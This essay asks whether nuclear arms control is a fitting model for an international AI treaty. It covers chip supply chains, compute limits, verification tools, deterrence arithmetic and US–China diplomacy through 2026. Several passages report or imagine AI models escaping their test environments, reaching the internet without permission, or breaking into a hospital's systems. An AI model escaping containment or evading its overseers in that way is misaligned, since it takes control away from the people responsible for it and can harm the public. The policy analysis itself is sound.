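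Chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium. Uranium ore is common, though enriching it is hard, while the most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe this supply chain but argue that it gives governments less control over chips than they have over bomb material. They cite reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and they expect Chinese manufacturers could eventually catch up. They conclude that export controls can delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it.

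People evaded nuclear controls too, so the smuggling is a weaker objection than it looks. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear export controls also delayed weapons programs, in several countries long enough for the government to change its mind.

A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium. A chip does a certain amount of work each day, so an inspector needs to know how many chips there are, how long they ran and what they produced.

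Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is well below the top speed of Nvidia's H100, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. A hundred such chips perform 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft ban on superintelligence, would take them

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁶) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

which is 289 days, or about nine and a half months. (The draft's own estimate of 117 days implies chips two and a half times as fast.)

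A hundred chips and their cooling use roughly 140 kilowatts, about as much as a supermarket, and no satellite would pick them out. A hundred thousand chips would finish the same run in seven hours but use as much electricity as a small city. A government that wants to cheat can therefore hide the run only by doing it more slowly.

The comparison with uranium has other limits. Hatz cites Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through its hardware but point out that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Chips can also be reused. The uranium in a warhead makes one bomb, but the same hundred chips can train another model the following year. Inspectors can therefore use a register of chips to judge what a country is capable of, but they still have to find out how it used them.

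### How better algorithms wear down a limit

A limit on operations is a substitute for a limit on what the finished model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing as efficiency improves. The table shows the example with efficiency tripling each year, as the draft ban estimates.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 100 chips | Chips needed to finish in 9½ months |
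|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 289 days | 100 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 96 days | 33 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 32 days | 11 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 11 days | 4 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 days | 1 or 2 |

After about 20 months, sixteen H100 chips could do the job in nine and a half months, and the draft ban would let anyone own that many without registering them. After three years, a developer who stayed just under the original limit would get results that would take 27 times as many operations today.

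Enriching uranium became easier too. A centrifuge plant needs roughly a fiftieth as much electricity as the diffusion plants the United States built in the 1940s, so it is much easier to hide. But that change took decades, and a bomb still needs kilograms of material.

Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up. They would then have to inspect more and more people, because a limit that applies to only a few companies today would cover university laboratories within four years. The draft would ban efficiency research to avoid this.

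Daley, who examined what arms control can teach governments about monitoring AI, notes that monitoring training can also miss gains in capability, because some models become more capable when they are given more computing time to reason about a question, without new training. He still thinks training is worth monitoring for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he calls training a warning indicator and does not expect it to remain a good one permanently.

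### What can inspectors measure?

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this case to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. They say AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful system before it did harm. Researchers are studying the numbers inside models to learn how the models reach their answers, but experts do not yet agree on what the results prove.

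This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what AI systems may do. It is weaker against one that limits training, because inspectors would only have to establish whether a training run took place and how large it was. Mauricio Baker took this approach in a 2023 paper on nuclear verification and AI treaties. According to Hatz, he argued that governments could make verification about as manageable as it had been for nuclear weapons if they focused on hardware and developed the methods and institutions in advance.

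Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two companies that are developing verification methods. Lucid Computing is writing software that would run in a protected area of the chip and report only whether the chip is training a model or running an approved one. Amodo Design reruns parts of a data centre's declared work and checks that the results match.

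An auditor can detect forbidden training by rerunning a small share of an operator's work. Suppose an operator divides a year's work into 10,000 pieces and falsifies 100 of them to hide such training. If rerunning a false piece always exposes it, an auditor who reruns about 320 pieces chosen at random, or 3% of the work, has a 96% chance of finding at least one false piece.

But the operator can defeat this audit by doing the forbidden training in another building, because the declared records would still be true. Free Times notes that both companies' methods miss hidden data centres and need the inspected party's cooperation. It also reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, want at least six layers of verification, including network monitoring, staff interviews, whistleblower protection and intelligence. Nuclear inspectors also widened their methods after discovering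 Iraq's secret programme.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that none of the new tools for verifying AI workloads is ready for a treaty. It adds that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Checking that a building is using no power is easier than checking what its chips are doing. Similarly, under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a mine would have been easier to recognise than a misused power station.

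### Copying a finished model

A country that has built one nuclear bomb needs more plutonium or uranium to build a second, but an AI model is a file that can be copied. A model made up of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, fits on a single hard drive and can be sent abroad in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

Klyman and Piliero conclude that once a developer releases a model openly, governments can do very little to stop it from spreading. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply with a little more training. Sastry and colleagues recognise that such releases could undermine controls on hardware, and that nuclear weapons pose no directly comparable problem.

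A stolen model still needs chips to run. A thief with ten chips can ask it for advice on making a poison, but he cannot run a million copies of it to do research. Hardware controls are therefore better at preventing rivals from using AI on a large scale than at preventing individuals from misusing it. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, the danger comes from individuals, so the nuclear precedent gives little support to that part of the argument for a world authority.

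### Private companies and ordinary customers

Governments built the first atomic bombs and have controlled nearly all nuclear weapons since, whereas companies do most AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

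War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone may order a nuclear attack. In both cases, one person makes a decision that could affect millions. A nuclear attack could kill millions in half an hour, while any harm from releasing an AI model comes later, through the people who use it.

Private ownership of AI is less of an obstacle to a treaty than critics suggest. Governments routinely license and inspect companies, and international inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most governments would more readily open a company's data centre to foreign inspectors than an army's, but the same data centre may serve both the company and the army.

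Nuclear technology and AI also differ in civilian value. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses across the whole economy. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, which makes little sense for a general-purpose technology. Its analysts see the rivalry over AI as an industrial competition for chips, factories, skilled people and energy. A government that accepted a low cap on computing would give up some of its future income as well as a weapon.

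Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military use, and AI has none. They are right about AI, since the same model can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent, but the nuclear line is less sharp than they claim. France extracts plutonium from used fuel for its power stations, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can go on to enrich it for bombs, which is why governments quarrelled over Iran's plants for two decades. Inspectors can still measure whether uranium is 4% or 90% enriched, but they have no similar test for how suited an AI model is to military use.

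### Does AI need a Hiroshima?

After August 1945, governments needed no persuading that atomic bombs were dangerous. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Russian translation by Minval Politika, stresses that AI has had no comparable moment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have recently reported that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The essay grants that this alarmed Washington, but argues that the incidents are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to sustain support for lasting controls.

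Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, expects a disaster to change this. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he imagined a rogue AI cutting off power to 93 million people for a month and causing two million deaths. He thought the American president would then go directly to his Chinese counterpart, but that neither could yet verify that the other had stopped.

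The nuclear record gives this idea mixed support. Serious proposals for international control followed Hiroshima, but all of them had failed within a few years. The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people, yet the hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within ten months. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Fear seems to help most when a modest agreement is already within negotiators' reach, so Harris's worry about the missing tools is well founded.

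### How likely must detection be?

Verification in arms control has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, but it has never had to be perfect. A simple model shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating.

If a government cheats and nobody finds out, it gains G. If the others catch it in time, it loses the prize and suffers a penalty L. When the chance of detection is p, the average result of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Complying gives zero, so compliance pays only when

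p > G ÷ (G + L).

| Size of the prize compared with the penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| A quarter | over 20% |
| Equal | over 50% |
| 4 times | over 80% |
| 25 times | over 96% |
| 100 times | over 99% |

In the invented test-ban example, seven inspections a year had a 55% chance of exposing at least one of five secret tests. That risk would deter a government if the tests were worth no more to it than about 1.2 times the penalty. A few underground explosions probably were not worth much more than that to a country that already had thousands of warheads, but a lasting lead in AI might be worth far more than any penalty a country's rivals could impose.

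Better algorithms make a secret training run harder to deter because they shorten it. Suppose the prize for finishing the run is 25 times the penalty for being caught. Deterrence then requires about a 96% chance that inspectors find the site before the run ends. If the run takes nine and a half months and the chance of finding the site is the same each month, that monthly chance must be about 29%. Two years later, better algorithms could let the same hundred chips finish in 32 days, and the monthly chance would have to be about 95%.

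The timing of detection matters as much as its likelihood. If inspectors find the site only after the cheat has finished and copied the model, the cheat keeps the prize G and incurs the penalty L. With a prize 25 times the penalty, cheating would then be worthwhile even if detection were certain. Daley likewise says that a system that catches a forbidden run too late provides information but no warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

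The size of G depends on what AI can do, and the critics' argument partly supports the other side. Horowitz and Kahn say that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, since even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. If so, a cheater would gain only a modest lead, and even far from perfect verification could deter cheating. They allow that superintelligence, which they call an unproven concept, might give its creator a lasting advantage.

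Some people want a ban because they believe superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that shares this belief has no reason to cheat, since it would expect to be destroyed too. The most dangerous cheat is a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage and could be controlled. Negotiators cannot measure that belief, and it might change after a treaty took effect.

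The model assumes that governments care only about average outcomes, but a cautious leader might comply at a lower chance of detection than it predicts. It also treats L as fixed, though rivals can raise it by threatening sanctions or sabotage, provided they are willing to carry out the threat.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley tests his ideas on a deliberately demanding hypothetical agreement. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Advance warning is useful to both if neither expects a small lead to last. If a large lead could be permanent, the country in front would have little reason to join.

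Such an agreement would expose secrets. To check the size of a run, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use this information to work out how fast the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis and which sites did military work. Monitoring missile silos exposed less because they stood apart from everything else. Biotechnology is at the other extreme, because the same steel tank can be used to make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors. Daley places large data centres between the two.

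New technology does not easily solve this problem. Even if a chip answers only yes or no, a year of its answers could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how often its machines break down. A rival could combine these answers with satellite pictures and hiring records, and store everything until it had better AI to analyse it.

Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Treaty opponents in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. During the test-ban debates, for example, critics pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its practicality depended on assumptions about geology and engineering, and each side chose the assumptions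 that suited it.

His remedy is to build what he calls filterability into the system. The monitors' equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the monitors had collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but he considers this unproven against a hostile state.

The loop is inferred from history, not measured, and it has not always held, since the Soviet government was ready to admit inspectors by 1987. But Daley gives a good reason to design and test the tools before governments commit to positions. Scientists from several countries spent two decades working out how to detect nuclear tests before the 1996 treaty, and he thinks that would be too long for AI. Panda (2026) also draws on the nuclear experience in *Trust, but P(verify)*. He and a co-author recommend starting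 the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose regular exchanges between verification experts.

### What is an imperfect comparison good for?

Hatz answers the critics by asking what people use the nuclear comparison for. Her review found that few of its uses require the two technologies to be closely alike:

- It supplies concepts. One group of researchers combined the nuclear arms race with the economics of patent races and found that investment in safety could increase the danger, because developers might respond by releasing immature systems sooner.
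- It supplies warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and concluded that AI developers cannot count on a long lead in which to do their safety work at the end.
- It makes ambitious ideas respectable. Governments once seriously discussed international ownership of atomic plants, so a similar proposal for AI is at least not unheard of.

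This is persuasive for researchers, with two reservations. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample leaves out people who considered the comparison and gave up on it. And if a failed parallel also counts as a valuable lesson, almost any comparison would be useful. Treaty drafters, however, need to know which institutions would work, and the works she reviewed are much more doubtful about that. Most of those that discuss an atomic agency for AI stress how poorly the model fits.

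The comparison can also give nuclear inspections too much credit. According to Minval Politika's translated essay, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early bomb programmes under heavy American pressure, and Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs after becoming democracies. An AI agency that copied only the inspections would therefore leave out much of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

The critics propose other models. Klyman and Piliero would limit behaviour instead of technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. They also cite a 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These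 work well when everyone wants the same result, as airlines do when they try to avoid collisions, but they are not designed to catch a government that hides a project because it hopes to dominate the others.

Nuclear safety may transfer better than nuclear arms control. The United States told the Soviet Union about electronic locks that stop anyone from using a warhead without a code, because it was safer if Soviet bombs had them too. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that rivals can share simple safety measures fairly easily but need close cooperation and trust to share complex ones. A government can regulate safety at home without a rival's trust or consent, though its companies will complain that the rival's companies are free to go faster. Nuclear power regulators make the operator show that the risk of an accident is below a set level, and several of the works Hatz reviewed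 would put the same burden on AI developers. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast discussion, argues that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks.

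## Do differences between the United States and China rule out a binding AI agreement?

Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI are American or Chinese, so a treaty that left out either country would do little to slow the technology. Sceptics doubt that the two countries will ever sign a treaty together, because their people hold different values, because one is a democracy and the other a one-party state, or because each wants to beat the other. People often conflate these reasons, but the distinction matters because a better bargain might resolve a clash of interests, while no bargain would make two peoples share the same values.

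### Can countries share rules without sharing values?

In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, researchers based in Britain and China, made a case for cooperation. Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* took it up three years later. They thought people often underestimated how much of the mistrust between East and West came from misunderstandings rather than real disagreements. China's 2017 national AI plan, for example, set a goal for the country to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English translations changed "a primary" to "the primary", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told an audience that China intended to dominate the industry by 2030.

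They also argued that people can agree on a practice while justifying it differently, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". A Buddhist who thinks the individual self is an illusion and a liberal who thinks it is sacred can support the same ban on torture. Critics fear that such agreements will be too vague to mean anything. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the five researchers cite, is a weak example because no nuclear state has joined it. The 1987 missile treaty is a better example, since Reagan and Gorbachev gave up weapons without sharing a political philosophy.

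Later research has found much agreement in written principles. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, reviewed 200 sets of guidelines and found at least 17 recurring principles. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a review of Chinese academic writing, also noted an apparent global convergence on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but thought progress so far fell well short of what ethical AI would require.

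Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of AI ethics across cultures, were more skeptical of the convergence. Many said that widely used frameworks assume one culture's ideas of harm, fairness and appropriateness, so they fail elsewhere or override local law and custom. This is close to Northrop's objection to a world constitution. It would be a serious objection to a global rule about what a chatbot may say on religion, but it matters much less for a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, because that number means the same in China and the United States.

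The two governments already use similar words about the most dangerous uses of AI. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that they should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Earlier that month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", in a speech quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi and Bessent may have meant control by different people, since a Chinese official who wants AI to obey the Communist Party and an American general who wants it to obey the president can both endorse human control.

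### What does each government want?

The governments disagree more openly about institutions. China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. In these plans, China gives the UN a central role, stresses national sovereignty and promises poorer countries better access to AI. As Li described it, the new organisation would coordinate rules and share technology, which is far less intrusive than inspecting Chinese laboratories. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

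The Trump administration does not want such a body. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He said he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

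Each position suits the country that holds it. China is behind in advanced chips and would have many supporters in an organisation where every country had one vote. The United States is ahead and could expect to be outvoted there, much as the Soviet Union expected to be in 1947.

The American position has also changed too quickly for a change in culture to explain it. In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly, and that July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to use AI. In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, China signed the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused.

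### Can a democracy and a one-party state trust each other's promises?

Differences between the political systems cause more trouble than differences in values, because they affect how far each side can rely on a promise.

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. He can make a lesser agreement on his own authority, but the next president can cancel it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes Trump telling Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump must leave office in January 2029. Many American politicians already want a quite different policy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, is further from Trump on this question than Xi is. VOA quotes Ansari, who called in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

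China's leaders can commit their country more quickly than American leaders can, but outsiders have fewer ways to find out whether they keep their word. If both governments promised to halt a certain kind of training and then secretly broke the promise, an American engineer could tell a newspaper or a senator, while a Chinese engineer who did the same might go to prison. The United States would therefore need more inspections in China than China needed in the United States to be equally confident, and Chinese negotiators would call that unfair.

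The differences between the United States and China are an obstacle to a binding AI agreement, but they do not rule one out. The Soviet Union was also a one-party state when it admitted American missile inspectors. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has let international inspectors into its chemical plants ever since. Those plants are less sensitive than its best AI laboratories, so the precedent shows only that China's political system does not prevent foreign inspection when the government sees a reason to accept it.

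### What have the two presidents agreed?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither government gave up much by making this promise, since neither had said it wanted to give the decision to a machine, and the promise came with no means of checking compliance. Still, both presidents had publicly endorsed a limit on military AI.

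Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worried that terrorists and criminals would misuse the technology. Specialists disagreed about how much the visit achieved. A 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The sociologist Junmin Wang, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought the summit achieved almost nothing on science and technology.

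The presidents had also promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the term. She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can help diplomats get through a summit, but it would be a poor basis for a limit that inspectors had to apply.

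Xi visited Washington in September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House also said that the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A Chinese statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" eight weeks later.

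The terms "superintelligence" and "super intelligence" could cause confusion in a treaty. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which nobody has yet built, so a ban on it would affect no existing product. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and a ban under that definition would outlaw existing products such as spelling checkers.

The fact sheet promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Shortly before that meeting, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as still being set up. The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, and they also discussed trade, drugs and Taiwan.

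On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding on military AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it. Bessent described it in more than one way:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".
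- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different rules. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. The first rule would seem to forbid these guns, but the other two probably would not. Bessent also did not say what counts as involvement. A commander who approves each target is involved, but so is one who presses a button in the morning and lets a thousand drones choose their own targets all day.

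### Can they compete and still cooperate?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent expected the dispute not to affect the military understanding. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

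It is doubtful that differences between the two countries rule out a binding agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. Waiting for a person to approve a decision reduces that speed, so the army is tempted to skip approval. The American armed forces feel the same temptation. In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand their use of AI and drones.

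Bessent also said that American laboratories must stay ahead because every attack carried out with AI came from Chinese models. But American companies' models were also dangerous, as some had escaped from tests. Trump was blunter about the competition, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

If both presidents believe this, a binding limit on the most capable systems will be very hard to negotiate, because each will expect the other to cheat when the prize is so large. Some narrower rules would still benefit both countries. Neither gains if the other mistakes a runaway AI program for a deliberate attack, or if a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Kennedy and Khrushchev's governments agreed to in 1963.

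### Must an agreement wait until both sides are vulnerable?

Researchers led by Benjamin Boudreaux at RAND argued in 2025 that the major powers were not ready for more than this. According to Hatz's summary, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from other countries. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and recognise what they would gain from restraint.

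The first part of this argument is a useful warning to American negotiators. A treaty that froze computing power at today's levels would preserve the American lead, and China would have the same reason to refuse it that Stalin had to refuse the Baruch Plan in 1946.

The history of the NPT supports the rest of the argument only in part, because mutual vulnerability may have been necessary for the treaty but was not enough. Soviet missiles could reach American cities by about 1960, but the treaty took another eight years. The Soviet government refused to sign while the United States was planning to give its European allies, including West Germany, a share in a nuclear fleet. The United States dropped the plan in the mid-1960s, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of a treaty while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam.

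With AI, a country's willingness to sign an agreement also depends on what it is vulnerable to. If the danger is that one country will dominate the other, the country ahead can feel safe, and has little reason to sign anything, until its rival catches up. If the danger is that developers will lose control of their own systems, both countries are already vulnerable, whichever is ahead, and their leaders would only have to believe it. A frightening accident could persuade them quickly, but so might good evidence from the joint work on testing that Bessent described.

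Waiting until the two countries are evenly matched may itself be dangerous. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors face particular dangers. Being evenly matched may therefore make leaders willing to sign an agreement but also make a disaster more likely before they sign.

Shaw and colleagues want governments, companies and security experts to shape AI jointly before today's choices limit what they can do later. Liao similarly said of military AI that people should do "this homework before paying a terrible price". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent for acting early, since it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. But the two superpowers gave up little by signing it, because missiles on the ground worked better, whereas AI companies expect to earn a great deal from the systems that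 a treaty would restrict.

Invented figures can illustrate why the timing of negotiations matters. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% without an agreement and 0.2% with one. Suppose also that negotiations would have a 20% chance of success now and a 60% chance in ten years, when both countries feel vulnerable.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Wait ten years, then negotiate | 14.1% |
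| Negotiate now and, if that fails, again in ten years | 12.1% |

An early attempt reduces the risk even though it will probably fail. It would be a mistake only if failure cut the later chance of success from 60% to less than about 23%. Zaidi and Dafoe found that failed negotiations can do harm, for example by exposing secrets, so a drop that large could happen if one side demanded intrusive inspections at the start. Comparing testing methods seems unlikely to do as much harm.

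### What would make a promise binding?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Shanghai hospital's computers. Once the incident channel exists, the United States will be able to warn China, but nobody has announced a duty to do so. If a treaty required a warning within 24 hours, failing to give one would breach it. China could then demand compensation or suspend some of its own obligations, and it could go to court if the treaty provided for one.

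A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulty over Denmark's claim to Greenland. The two countries later quarrelled about the eastern part of the island, and in 1933 the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that his spoken answer bound Norway. The judges knew what he had said because he had recorded it. But nobody has published the words that Trump and Xi exchanged in Shenzhen, and neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the present Court.

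Company promises are easier to obtain than a binding agreement, but companies can also withdraw them more easily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Seven months earlier, Semafor reported, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, because it did not want to fall behind competitors.

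On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese company has signed it. An executive who wants to slow down still has to worry about competitors who don't, which is the best argument for a law that binds them all.

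### What about everyone else?

A treaty between the United States and China would bind only those two countries but affect many others. The American chip rule of November 2026 similarly affects five countries whose governments had no vote on it. According to HeadTopics, it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

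Other countries have more say at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's capabilities and risks. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, and the United States cast one of the two votes against. The panel may help governments agree on the facts, but neither body can order a government or a company to do anything.

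Binding international law on AI exists elsewhere. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, and the European Union's AI Act applies in all 27 member states. Neither covers the military uses that worried the presidents in Shenzhen.

| Arrangement | Participants | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | United States and China | No |
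| AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) | United States and China | No duties announced |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (2026) | United States and China, according to Bessent | No published text |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | All UN members may take part in the dialogue | No |
| White House accord (2026) | The American president and six companies | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States inside and outside Europe | Yes, for those that ratify it, but it exempts national security |
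| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 countries | Yes, but it exempts military uses |

Other countries have bargaining power even with China and the United States outside the binding rules. Making the most advanced chips requires Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and many countries have the land and electricity that new data centres need. States without nuclear weapons had less to bargain with in the 1960s, yet they changed the NPT. The identical American and Soviet drafts of 1967 did not require the countries that already had the bomb to disarm. After Mexico, Sweden and others objected, the final treaty committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.
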